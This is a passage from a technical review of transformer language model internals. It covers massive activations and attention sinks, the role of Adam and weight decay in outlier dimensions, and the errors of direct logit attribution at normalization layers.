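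The timing also fits, since in Llama 2 the length of the first token's vector and the attention that token receives both jump at around layer 2 (*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, 2026). *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traces one example sentence through models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. Where ordinary attention layers are rare, massive activations occur as isolated spikes just before them, and only at the sink tokens. As these layers become more frequent, the spikes merge into the usual plateau. This suggests that models produce massive activations for ordinary attention to use.

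Nevertheless, a model can have sinks without massive activations, as the retraining experiments in a later section show.

### A single gating coordinate

The quadratic formula depends on SiLU having almost no effect. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked this in six models by comparing the gate values of the first token before and after SiLU. A cosine similarity and a length ratio close to 1 would mean that SiLU changes little. In LLaMA2-7B, the main example in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the cosine similarity is 0.97 and the length ratio is 0.81. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they are 0.23 and 0.16, so SiLU removes most of the signal.

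Mao and colleagues propose that one coordinate of the amplifying layer's input controls the massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894. In one random sequence of tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others, and no other coordinate of the first token exceeded 2 in absolute value. They then fed the layer random vectors with a few large entries. The output had massive activations when the largest entry was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in coordinate 0 or 1742.

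Their theorem explains this by letting one input coordinate i grow while the others stay fixed. If its value is x, the gate value and the W_up value of each neuron both grow in proportion to x, so their product grows with x². SiLU removes the neurons whose gate value becomes negative. For large positive x the output is therefore

x² (α₁ω₁ + … + α_mω_m) + smaller terms

Here m is the number of neurons, and ωⱼ is column j of W_down, scaled to length 1. If W_gate(j, i) is positive, the coefficient αⱼ is W_gate(j, i) · W_up(j, i) times the column's original length. Otherwise, αⱼ is zero. For coordinate 894, a single neuron accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of the squared α's. Its column of W_down is already concentrated in a few coordinates, as a massive activation is, so the layer only has to scale it up.

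The two accounts describe essentially the same amplifier if the trigger direction s lies near one axis, because (s · h)² is then roughly the square of one coordinate. They differ in how they treat sign. A purely quadratic function gives the same output for h and −h, but SiLU lets only one sign through. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token in ten sentences and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next attention layer, which was normally 0.89. Setting the coordinate to −25 removed the massive activations and cut the share to about 0.46, even though (−25)² is larger than 8.8², so the explanation needs the gate as well as the square.

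The same experiment also weakens the claim that a single coordinate controls the sink. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, so the sink survived even when coordinate 894 had a value typical of ordinary tokens. Something else in the first token's vector must help trigger the amplifier. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that several coordinates or columns share control in some models, and they do not explain why training settles on a particular coordinate.

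### A single emergence layer

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also trace the origin to one place but differ on how much each component contributes. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations appear at layer 7, and attention sinks follow in the next layer. Before layer 7, RMSNorm enlarges the first token about as much as the others. At layer 7, the normalization before the feed-forward layer produces a much larger output for the first token, because that token's values have become concentrated in coordinates with large gains. The feed-forward layer then does most of the amplification.

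This difference comes largely from where each paper counts the gains. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* folds them into the feed-forward matrices, so the amplification that Shi and colleagues attribute to normalization is part of its matrix S_k. An analyst who works with folded weights will not see the gains' contribution separately.

Shi and colleagues also tried to make the first token's vector less rigid. Starting at the layer where massive activations emerge, they masked a tenth of the attention input's coordinates, choosing those with large gains. This weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. These small improvements suggest that sinks can be stronger than the model needs.

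### Why a model would want a sink

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to attend to something. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this as a widely discussed explanation of sinks. A head can effectively switch itself off by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Sink tokens do have unusually small value vectors, as Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) confirmed in their own models in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*. Most proposed purposes for sinks build on the idea that they let heads switch off.

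Sun and colleagues (2024) interpret massive activations as an implicit bias, a constant that the model adds to its attention. Since the normalized vector of the first token is the same for every text, its value vector is too, and a head that attends to it adds a fixed vector to its output. If massive activations serve this purpose, a model with another source of constants should not need them. McClendon and colleagues summarize a test of this prediction, in which models with explicit, learnable bias parameters did not develop massive activations. Gu and colleagues instead interpret the sink as a bias in the keys, which absorbs surplus attention and contributes nothing to the output. Small value vectors favour their interpretation, but both can be right if some heads use the constant and others do not.

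McClendon and colleagues also cite Barbero and colleagues (2025), who argue that sinks limit mixing. Every attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart, especially in long texts. A head that attends to the first token mixes in little from the rest of the text.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* proposes instead that sinks help heads attend to nearby tokens, because the first token absorbs attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. The paper reports that sink heads mostly attend to tokens close by. To test the idea, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models whose loss counted different ranges of positions in the text. The sink rate was 46 percent when all positions from 1 to 4,096 counted, 13 percent when only positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted, and 1.2 percent when only positions 2,048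 to 4,096 counted.

This result fits poorly with the argument about mixing, which suggests that long texts should make sinks more useful. But the sink rate was measured on 64-token passages, and the models trained only on later positions had never had to predict anything that early in a text. Part of the decline may therefore reflect how these models behave outside their training range. Massive activations did not disappear along with the sinks. In the model trained on positions 1,024 to 4,096, the largest activation rose about tenfold, to 38,470.

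Experiments with gated attention give stronger evidence that sinks serve to turn heads off. The researchers added a gate that multiplies each head's output by a number computed from the current token's vector. The sink rate dropped from 46 to 6.4 percent, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. A gate with a fixed learned value, which can't respond to the text, left the sink rate at 41 percent. Sinks thus seem to adjust how much a head contributes at each token. This fits both the mixing and the short-range explanation, since either could be the reason for turning a head down.

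### Damping gradients at the sink

None of these purposes requires activations in the thousands. Once a few coordinates dominate the vector, normalization gives almost the same result however large they are. Chen and colleagues look for the reason in training, where the size of the vector does matter. Training adjusts the weights using gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each internal value. The computation runs backwards from the output, and attention weights direct it just as they direct information forwards. If a_ts is the attention that token t gives to token s, and g_t is the gradient at the head's output for token t, the gradient at the value vector of s is

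a_ss g_s + a_(s+1)s g_(s+1) + … + a_Ts g_T

where T is the last token. A token that receives attention from all later tokens thus also collects gradients from all of them, and Chen and colleagues call it a gradient sink. Let M be the sum of these attention weights. Assuming that the gradients g_t have a common average μ, their first theorem shows that the expected squared length of the gradient at the value vector is at least M²‖μ‖². In a text of 2,048 tokens, M averages 1. If every token gives half its attention to the first one, M is 1,024 there, and the part of the gradient that the tokens share is about a thousand times its usual size.

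They measured the gradient entering the attention layers in two models they had trained and in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the values and some through the keys. The first token's query has a gradient of exactly zero because the token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the query is.

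Their second theorem explains how a large vector protects the layers below from this gradient. Since RMSNorm(cx) = RMSNorm(x) for any positive constant c, a small change to cx has the same effect on the output as a change c times smaller to x, and the gradient shrinks by a factor of c. In general, with g as the gradient at the output of the normalization layer and γ as its gains,

‖gradient at x‖ ≤ (largest gain in absolute value) · ‖g‖ / RMS(x)

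In the earlier example, a token with a scale of 47 passes back less than a hundredth as much gradient as a token with a scale of 0.2 would. Massive activations could therefore serve to keep the gradient sink from disturbing earlier layers.

If that is right, weakening the gradient by other means should make massive activations unnecessary while leaving the sinks in place. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, a change to the attention layer that multiplies each value vector v by r / (r + C), where r is the squared length of v and C is a constant learned for each head. A value vector with r = 9C keeps 90 percent of its length, but one with r = C/9 keeps only 10 percent. Gradients perpendicular to v shrink by the same factor, and gradients along v shrink to 28 percent in the second case. Since sink tokens have small value vectors, V-scale mainly affects them.

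In a model with 300 million parameters, V-scale reduced the first token's gradient from about 40 times that of its neighbours to 5.6 times. The massive activations became much smaller, but the sinks remained and grew slightly stronger in several layers. A model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern and performed about as well as its unmodified version on standard benchmarks.

V-scale also changes the values on the forward pass, which might have caused the drop in massive activations. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another 300-million-parameter model with the values unchanged and only the gradients reduced. Massive activations declined by a similar amount and most of the sinks remained, which is good evidence that gradients contribute to massive activations. The experiments cover only Llama-like models of up to a billion parameters, and they do not rule out that the data,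 the optimizer or the numerical precision also play a part.

McClendon and colleagues checked the bound independently in their 51-million-parameter model. They removed large coordinates of the sink token one at a time, and the gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. The damping thus depends on the scale of the whole vector. They also point out that the bound sets only a minimum size, so it doesn't explain why the vector stops growing. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, seems to limit its growth. The peak size of the massive activation in their models fell roughly with the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, switching weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while the sink rate fell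 from 46 to 34 percent.

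## Whether the Adam optimizer causes outlier dimensions

A long vector at the first token can protect earlier layers from a large gradient, but the protection depends only on the vector's length. It therefore doesn't explain why that length is concentrated in a few coordinates, or why there are outlier dimensions that are large at ordinary tokens. The main suspected cause of both is Adam, which, with its variants, is used to train most transformers. In small models whose architecture treats all axes alike, Adam produces outliers and plain gradient descent does not. However, outliers can also appear when Adam works in a rotated basis, and Adam produces few of them in a model without normalization layers.

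### How Adam rescales each weight

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a small number η, the learning rate. In practice it computes the gradient on a random batch of text at each step, hence the name stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

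m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

Both start at zero, so at step t Adam corrects them to m̂ = m / (1 − 0.9ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − 0.999ᵗ). It then updates the weight w:

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. How much a weight moves depends mostly on the consistency of its gradient and hardly on the gradient's size. A weight moves by about η at every step whether its gradient is always 0.0001 or always 100. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ is close to zero and the weight barely moves.

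If a model has two weights and the first gradient is (3, 1), gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 1). For Adam, m̂ and √v̂ are both (3, 1), so the step goes along (1, 1). In a rotated basis whose first axis points along the gradient, the gradient is (3.16, 0), and Adam's step goes along (1, 0), which is the direction of the gradient. Gradient descent takes the same step in both bases, while Adam's two steps differ by 27 degrees. If the rotation is slightly off, so that the gradient is (3.16, 0.001), Adam's first step goes along (1, 1) in the rotated basis, 45 degrees away from the gradient.

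### Rotation symmetry

Let R be a rotation, and write the weights w in rotated coordinates as Rw. The gradient g becomes Rg, so a gradient descent step with learning rate η gives Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg), the rotated version of the ordinary result. Since this holds at every step, the two training runs stay rotated copies of each other. The same is true with momentum, because a weighted sum of past gradients rotates along with them. Adam lacks this property because it squares each gradient entry separately, and squaring the entries of Rg does not generally give R times the squared entries of g.

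In a transformer, the relevant rotation is the one from the first section, which rotates the residual stream and changes every matrix that writes to it or reads from it to match. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) states that two networks related in this way give the same outputs throughout training with SGD, but not with Adam, if they see the same data in the same order. The SGD result requires normalization layers that treat all axes alike. If the initial weights come from the same Gaussian, every rotated version of the starting point is equally likely, and this remains true of the network as SGD trains it. Training with SGD therefore gives no reason to expect outliers along the axes.

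Singh (2026) shows in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that a rule using only the current gradient matrix G keeps the rotational symmetry if and only if its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is some function of GGᵀ. A rotation Q that turns G into GQ leaves GGᵀ unchanged, since GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ, so the update rotates in the same way as the gradient. No rule that applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately has this form. A version of Adam that divides the updates to all weights by one shared number does keep the symmetry, so standard Adam breaks it by using separate statistics for each weight.

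Singh also tested whether Adam depends on the basis inside attention heads. A head's attention scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so rotating both in the same way leaves the scores unchanged. He trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such a rotation. With gradient descent, each pair stayed equivalent up to numerical noise. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as two copies that differed by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56 percent of their size. This shows that Adam's result depends on the basis in a transformer, but the rotation acts inside the head and the experiment does not measure outliers in the residual stream.

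The symmetry argument has two limits. First, as Singh notes, Adam behaves the same if the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped, so it may favour the axes as a group, but nothing in Adam favours coordinate 138 over coordinate 139. Second, broken symmetry allows features to align with the axes but does not imply that a few coordinates become huge, since an optimizer could align features with the axes while keeping all coordinates about the same size. Only experiments can show what Adam does in practice.

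### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause by ruling out candidates in their 200-million-parameter model. They first replaced LayerNorm with the single-gain RMSNorm from the first section. The model trained equally well, and its activations had tails as heavy as before or slightly heavier, so outliers do not require LayerNorm's axis-dependence.

The second proposed cause was rounding. Computers store activations with limited precision, and adding a small number to a much larger one loses digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model might therefore keep features of different sizes in different coordinates. But rotating the finished model, as described in the first section, hardly changed the loss, so the trained model's forward pass doesn't need large values to lie on particular axes. Rounding could still matter during training,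 when the gradients also vary widely in size.

To test that, Elhage and colleagues put fixed random rotations into the model before training. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applies the same rotation to what it reads from the stream and the inverse to what it writes. Without rounding, this model would compute the same thing as an ordinary one because the rotations cancel, but the additions in the stream happen in a different basis from the layers' weights. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers share a basis. Both models reached the same loss as the baseline within about a billion tokens.

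In both models, the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3. If rounding in the additions had caused the outliers, they would have appeared in the stream. In the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails reappeared in full once the activations were expressed in the basis of the layers' weights. In the independent-rotations model, the tails at the layers' inputs were small and mostly confined to early layers. A single layer can therefore produce only a slight effect, and large outliers need many layers that write in the same basis.

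These results fit well with Adam being the cause of outlier dimensions, because Adam computes its statistics in the basis that stores the weights. But Elhage and colleagues only tentatively concluded that it was. They had not changed the optimizer in any of these runs, and they allowed that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible. Rounding inside the layers also happens in the weights' basis, so the rotations cannot fully separate its effect from Adam's. They considered the evidence against rounding strong but not conclusive.

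### Replacing Adam

A direct test is to train the same model with SGD instead of Adam. When a 12-million-parameter transformer is trained with Adam on short, simple children's stories, its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) ends above 100. With SGD and momentum, it stays near 0 throughout training. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a model this small. Because the losses match, the SGD model's lack of outliers doesn't simply mean that it learned less.

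Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared more optimizers on a larger model. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters on web text for 40,000 steps (about 5 billion tokens), and trained the SGD models for eight times as long. All models in the table use RMSNorm with a single gain and softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of the attention softmax. A head's attention weights can then add up to less than 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to doesn't need a sink.

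| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

Kaul and colleagues attribute the outliers to both of Adam's running averages. The table suggests that the average of squared gradients matters more. Training using SGD with momentum, which averages only the gradients, gives a kurtosis of 5, while training using RMSProp, which averages only their squares, gives 70. The SGD run without momentum is weaker evidence because its perplexity is far higher than Adam's.

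OrthoAdam, which Kaul and colleagues designed, separates Adam's statistics from the axes while keeping its speed. Each weight matrix gets its own random rotation Q, fixed throughout training. At every step, OrthoAdam multiplies the gradient by Q, computes the averages m and v and the update in the rotated basis, and multiplies the update by Qᵀ to return it to the original basis. The weights themselves stay in the original basis. In the two-weight example, Q could turn the gradient (3, 1) into (2.83, 1.41), and the step would be along (1, 1) in the rotated basis, which is a different direction in the original one. Since every matrix has a different Q, the layers no longer share a basis in which large updates can add up. With OrthoAdam, the model in the table reached nearly the same perplexity as with Adam and had a kurtosis of 3.0.

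This is the best evidence that the basis of Adam's statistics matters, because OrthoAdam and Adam differ in little else. But the same experiments limit the claim. With a separate gain for each coordinate, as in ordinary RMSNorm, OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 381, compared with 230 for Adam. With LayerNorm, OrthoAdam gave 188. Per-coordinate gains depend on the axes, so they may be enough to bring outliers back, although Elhage and colleagues found that Adam can produce outliers without them. With a single gain but the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam gave 323.

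The longer runs, which cover 42 billion tokens, with separate results for the first token, indicate where this last value comes from. All of these models have about 130 million parameters and a single gain, and one group follows the Llama 2 design.

| Training | GPT-2: first token | GPT-2: other tokens | Llama 2: first token | Llama 2: other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
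| Adam, softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone removes most of the excess kurtosis at ordinary tokens, where it reflects outlier dimensions, but barely reduces it at the first token. Softmax-1 alone reduces the first token's kurtosis to about the level of other tokens. This suggests that Adam produces the outlier dimensions, while the need for an attention sink adds the massive activations. Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena are unrelated and need separate solutions.

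The Llama 2 results do not fit this division. OrthoAdam alone changes nothing, softmax-1 alone leaves the kurtosis of the other tokens at 181, and only the combination brings the kurtosis down. What happens at the first token therefore seems to influence the other tokens in that design. The paper's most striking result, a fall in kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, comes from changing the optimizer and the softmax together, so it does not show how much Adam contributes at that size.

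The first token's kurtosis of 446 under OrthoAdam is also hard to reconcile with the symmetry argument. These models have no per-coordinate gains, and attention doesn't depend on the stream's axes, so if OrthoAdam's rotations were completely random, a long vector at the first token should point in a random direction and have a kurtosis near 3. One possible explanation is that the rotations aren't completely random. For a single 768 × 768 weight matrix, a completely random Q would have about 348 billion entries, so any usable version needs a more structured Q, which might preserve some trace of the axes. The experiments do not test this guess.

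### Does Adam need the axes?

Elhage et al. and Kaul et al. both found that models train about as well when Adam's basis doesn't match the residual stream's. Two other experiments seem to contradict this. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a 124-million-parameter language model worse after a random rotation of the whole parameter space. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports the same for a 125-million-parameter GPT-2, using repeated shuffles and small rotations to approximate a full rotation.

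The difference probably comes from which weights the rotation mixes. A rotation of the whole parameter space combines weights from different layers, so Adam can no longer give each layer or type of matrix its own step size. "Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions" found that rotations within a layer did less damage, and OrthoAdam rotates each matrix separately. Adam may therefore benefit from the grouping of weights into layers and matrices without benefiting from the particular axes of the residual stream. If so, outlier dimensions are a by-product of training that the model could do without, although a trained model may depend on them.

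### Why a few large coordinates?

Adam's rescaling also needs suitable conditions in the model to produce large outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) kept AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and varied the normalization layers. They measured outliers by computing the root mean square of each of the d coordinates over many tokens, then the kurtosis of those d values without subtracting their mean. This measure is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and d if a single one dominates. All the usual normalization layers led to large outliers, including RMSNorm without gains, which had the highest kurtosis. Without normalization layers, the kurtosis peaked at about 20, and in early layers it was up to 10,000 times lower than in the standard model.

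AdamW alone therefore does not produce large outliers in every transformer. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of normalization, because the modified model also scales down each layer's output and limits how extreme the attention scores can become. But normalization could plausibly help outliers grow, because it removes a vector's original scale before the next layer receives it.

The question remains why the growth should go into a few coordinates. Put the activations in a table X with n rows for tokens and d columns for coordinates, scaled so that the mean square of all entries is 1, and let K be the kurtosis measure of He and colleagues. Then

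n²d · K + (squared dot products of different columns) = (squared dot products of all pairs of rows)

where each bracket stands for a sum, and the pairs of rows include each row with itself. The right side depends only on the lengths of the tokens' vectors and the angles between them, so a rotation doesn't change it. If tokens become more alike, the right side grows, and the left side must grow with it. That can happen because a few columns become dominant, which raises K, or because different columns become correlated.

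Suppose two tokens both have the vector (√2, 0). The right side is 16. On the left, K is 2, the first term is 16, and the second is 0. If we rotate both vectors to (1, 1), the right side is still 16, but K is 1 and both terms on the left are 8.

*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses this identity to argue that Adam pushes the growth into K because it handles each weight separately. The optimizer SOAP, which rescales gradients in a rotated basis, can instead push the growth into the correlations between columns. The paper derives that SOAP's expected increase in K per step is no larger than that of an optimizer like Adam. Consistent with this account, He et al. found that SOAP reduces outliers in language models. However, the derivation is for image compression, and an upper limit on SOAP's growth does not show that Adam must produce outliers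 as large as those in transformers.

### Growth against weight decay

McClendon and colleagues examined what keeps large coordinates large once they exist. They studied the sink token, so their results concern massive activations more directly than outlier dimensions. AdamW adds weight decay to Adam: at each step it shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, where λ is the decay coefficient. Collect all the weights that write to one coordinate into a vector w, and let g̃ be their gradient after Adam's rescaling. The update is

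w ← w − η(g̃ + λw)

For small η, the squared length of w changes by about −2η(w · g̃ + λ‖w‖²), so w grows if

−(w · g̃) / ‖w‖² > λ

The left side measures how strongly training pushes the weights to grow in the direction they already have. In Pythia-410m, λ is 0.01. With the raw gradient, the left side was about 0.0001 for the large coordinates, a hundred times too small to offset the decay. With the rescaled gradient, it was above 0.01 for the large coordinates and near zero for randomly chosen ones. Rescaling amplifies a small but consistent gradient because it divides the gradient by the root of its average square, which is also small.

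This gives Adam a concrete role in maintaining the large coordinates, and it agrees with the optimizer comparisons. But the models were all trained with Adam-type optimizers, so the result doesn't show what would have happened with SGD, which might run with a smaller λ. McClendon and colleagues also approximated the rescaling from gradients on 200 batches of another text collection instead of using the optimizer's own history.

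To test the role of weight decay, they continued training their 51-million-parameter model for 8,000 steps from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without decay. The median size of the activations kept rising without decay. With decay, it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent when the learning rate followed its usual downward schedule. The largest activation levelled off at the constant rate but did not clearly fall.

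The peak size of the massive activation is roughly proportional to 1/√λ. This follows if the push to grow, the left side of the inequality, weakens in proportion to 1/m², where m is the size of the activation. Growth then stops when c/m² = λ for some constant c, so m = √(c/λ). But McClendon and colleagues chose the exponent to match the measured peaks, so the agreement is not independent evidence for the explanation. The explanation also covers only the activation's rise and peak. During the decline, the weights that write to the largest coordinate kept growing, from a length of 10.8 to 11.5, and McClendon and colleagues did not establish why these larger weights produced a smaller activation.

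Randomness in training seems to decide which coordinates become large. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest value moved from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. With another seed, it ended up in coordinate 263. In Pythia-410m, the three coordinates that ended up largest had been the top three since about step 4,000 of 143,000. These results are consistent with Adam, which applies the same rule to every coordinate, so an early lead must come from the random initial weights or the order of the data. However, Adam's rescaling doesn't explain which early leaders stay large, because those that later collapsed received about the same push as those that didn't.

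### Axes that recur across models

If the axes of the residual stream are special, they might carry meaning as well as large values. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this in 12 language models from six families, including three sizes of Mamba, which does not use attention. They recorded the residual stream of two models on the same 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured that correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's coordinates. A rotation leaves all distances between sentences unchanged, so any drop in the correlation must come from the axes.

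The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small but was in the same direction in all 12 comparisons with Pythia-160m, including one with a second Pythia-160m trained from another seed. Rotation also slightly weakened the match with brain scans of people who read the sentences, lowering the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The pattern was the same for linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is.

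De Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it did far better than the original axes in comparisons between models and with linguistic properties. They therefore call the original axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random axes but far from the best available. An analyst can find real structure in single coordinates of the residual stream, but most of what the model represents lies in other directions.

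These recurring axes are consistent with the finding that large coordinates differ between seeds, because the matching procedure lets any coordinate pair with any other. Coordinate 207 in one model may correspond to coordinate 263 in another. The recurring axes are also probably not just a side effect of massive activations, because de Varda and colleagues found that the first token and final punctuation inflated the results and excluded them.

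Most of the advantage of the original axes over random ones develops during training. In five sizes of Pythia, it was 0.003 at initialization, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after 143,000 steps, with most of the increase after step 30,000. The largest coordinates of Pythia-410m were established long before then, which suggests that the alignment of meaning with the axes and the growth of huge values are partly separate processes.

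Adam could cause both outlier dimensions and meaningful axes. De Varda and colleagues mention it as one possible source of the axes' meaning, because it separately scales the update to each weight that connects a feed-forward neuron to a residual stream coordinate. A coordinate that receives most of its input from a few neurons could then come to represent what those neurons respond to, and neurons tend to be similar across models because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. But de Varda and colleagues did not compare optimizers, so Adam's role in giving the axes meaning is only a hypothesis, unlike its role in producing outliers in small models.

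## Attributing an output to components across a normalization layer

Whatever causes a few coordinates to be large, attributing a trained model's output to its components requires handling the division by the normalization scale. The standard method, frozen normalization, treats this scale as a constant. Its attributions add up to the model's output, but they can differ a lot from the effect of removing a component. This difference is easy to measure at the last normalization layer, but at earlier layers it is mixed with errors from other nonlinear parts of the network.

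### Folding, freezing and adding up

Once the analyst has folded the final normalization layer into the unembedding matrix, direct logit attribution (DLA) comes down to one formula. For a component with output c at the last token, and with s as the scale recorded there,

DLA(c) = c · w / s

where w is the column of the folded unembedding matrix that belongs to the chosen token. The outputs of all components add up to the stream r, so the attributions add up to r · w / s. This is the token's logit, apart from a constant that comes from the offsets.

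The components can be any terms that sum to the residual stream, not only whole heads or layers. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that fixing the normalization scale at its recorded value leaves the result of the run unchanged, so the analyst can apply the normalization layer to each term separately.

"Freezing" can also mean a more drastic change. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the scales in GPT-2 Small with averages over several prompts. When he did this in all layers at once, the loss, normally about 3, either became undefined or stayed far above 20. The attribution method does not have this problem because it uses each token's scale from the run under study and therefore reproduces that run exactly.

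Heimersheim repaired the model by replacing the scales gradually during fine-tuning. He takes this as evidence that treating LayerNorm as linear probably hides no important behaviour. This is weak support for attributions in the original model, because a model can learn to do without something it used before.

### Removing a component changes the scale

Frozen normalization describes how the parts of one vector add up, but it does not predict what the layer would output without one of them. In the two-number example from the first section, where the stream was (3, 4), deleting the component that wrote (3, 0) raised the second normalized coordinate from 1.131 to 1.414. The component therefore has an effect of 1.131 − 1.414 = −0.283 on a coordinate it never wrote to, while the frozen scale gives it an effect of 0.

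Baroni and colleagues define the direct effect (DE) of a component by this kind of removal. They subtract c from the final stream, normalize again, and take the difference between the old and new logits. With s′ as the scale after the removal, a little algebra gives

DE(c) = DLA(c) + [(r − c) · w] · (1/s − 1/s′)

The second term is what DLA leaves out. It consists of the rest of the stream's contribution, multiplied by the change in the inverse of the scale. For RMSNorm, the new scale follows from

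s′² = s² − (2 r · c − ‖c‖²) / d

so the frozen scale is exact only if 2 r · c equals ‖c‖². Removing a component that points the same way as the stream usually lowers the scale. Removing one that cancels part of the stream raises it.

A small change in scale can produce a large relative error. Suppose DLA attributes 0.5 of a token's logit to a head, and the rest of the stream contributes 20. If removing the head lowers the scale by 1 percent, the rest contributes 20.2, so the head's direct effect is 0.3 rather than 0.5. The error is smaller for the difference between two logits. If the rest of the stream favours one token over the other by 3, the same change in scale shifts that difference by only 0.03.

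### How large the error is in GPT-2

For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared DLA with the direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average absolute difference between the two measures by the average absolute direct effect.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Average error of DLA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
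| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 58% | 39–75% |
| LN-free | 0% | 0–0% |

The result for the LN-free model follows from its construction. Baroni and colleagues removed normalization by fine-tuning, which makes the final layer linear, so s and s′ are equal and the missing term is zero. The error of about half in the original model is the informative result. Ordinary fine-tuning clearly did not remove this error, though it may not have made it worse, since the intervals for the original and fine-tuned models overlap widely.

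A constant factor would not correct DLA, because Baroni and colleagues found that the error was not consistently proportional to the size of the direct effect. They also measured the logit of a single token, so the missing term includes everything the rest of the stream contributes to that token. Their figure may therefore overstate the error for studies that use logit differences.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), an earlier study of how GPT-2 completes a range of years with a later year, was more reassuring. Its main analysis multiplies the outputs of components by the unembedding matrix and skips the normalization. As a check, the researchers replaced a component's output only on its direct path to the logits, normalized the result, and compared the logits before and after the replacement. For the three most important neurons in one feed-forward layer, the two methods gave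 the same pattern across years and differed only in magnitude. The researchers concluded that concerns about the simpler method "are not dire".

The two findings are compatible. When one component is removed, the missing term equals the logits from the rest of the stream times a factor that is the same for every token in the vocabulary. If that factor is small, a strong pattern across tokens survives even though the individual values are inaccurate. An analyst can use the simpler method to find which years a neuron promotes, but it is riskier for ranking heads by their attributions or reporting what percentage of a logit a head supplies.

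At the final layer, there is little reason to accept the error, because the direct effect can be computed without rerunning the model. It takes only a subtraction, a normalization and a multiplication, using vectors that the analyst has already recorded. However, direct effects do not add up to the logit. In the example, the component that wrote (0, 4) has a direct effect of (−0.566, 1.131). The direct effects of the two components sum to (0.283, 0.849), although the normalized vector is (0.849, 1.131). DLA is therefore the right tool for splitting up an output, even though the direct effect is the right one for predicting a removal.

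### Models that normalize a layer's output

The method also needs the right normalization in the right place. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two generations of open models, do not normalize what a layer reads. They apply RMSNorm to what the layer produces and then add the result to the stream:

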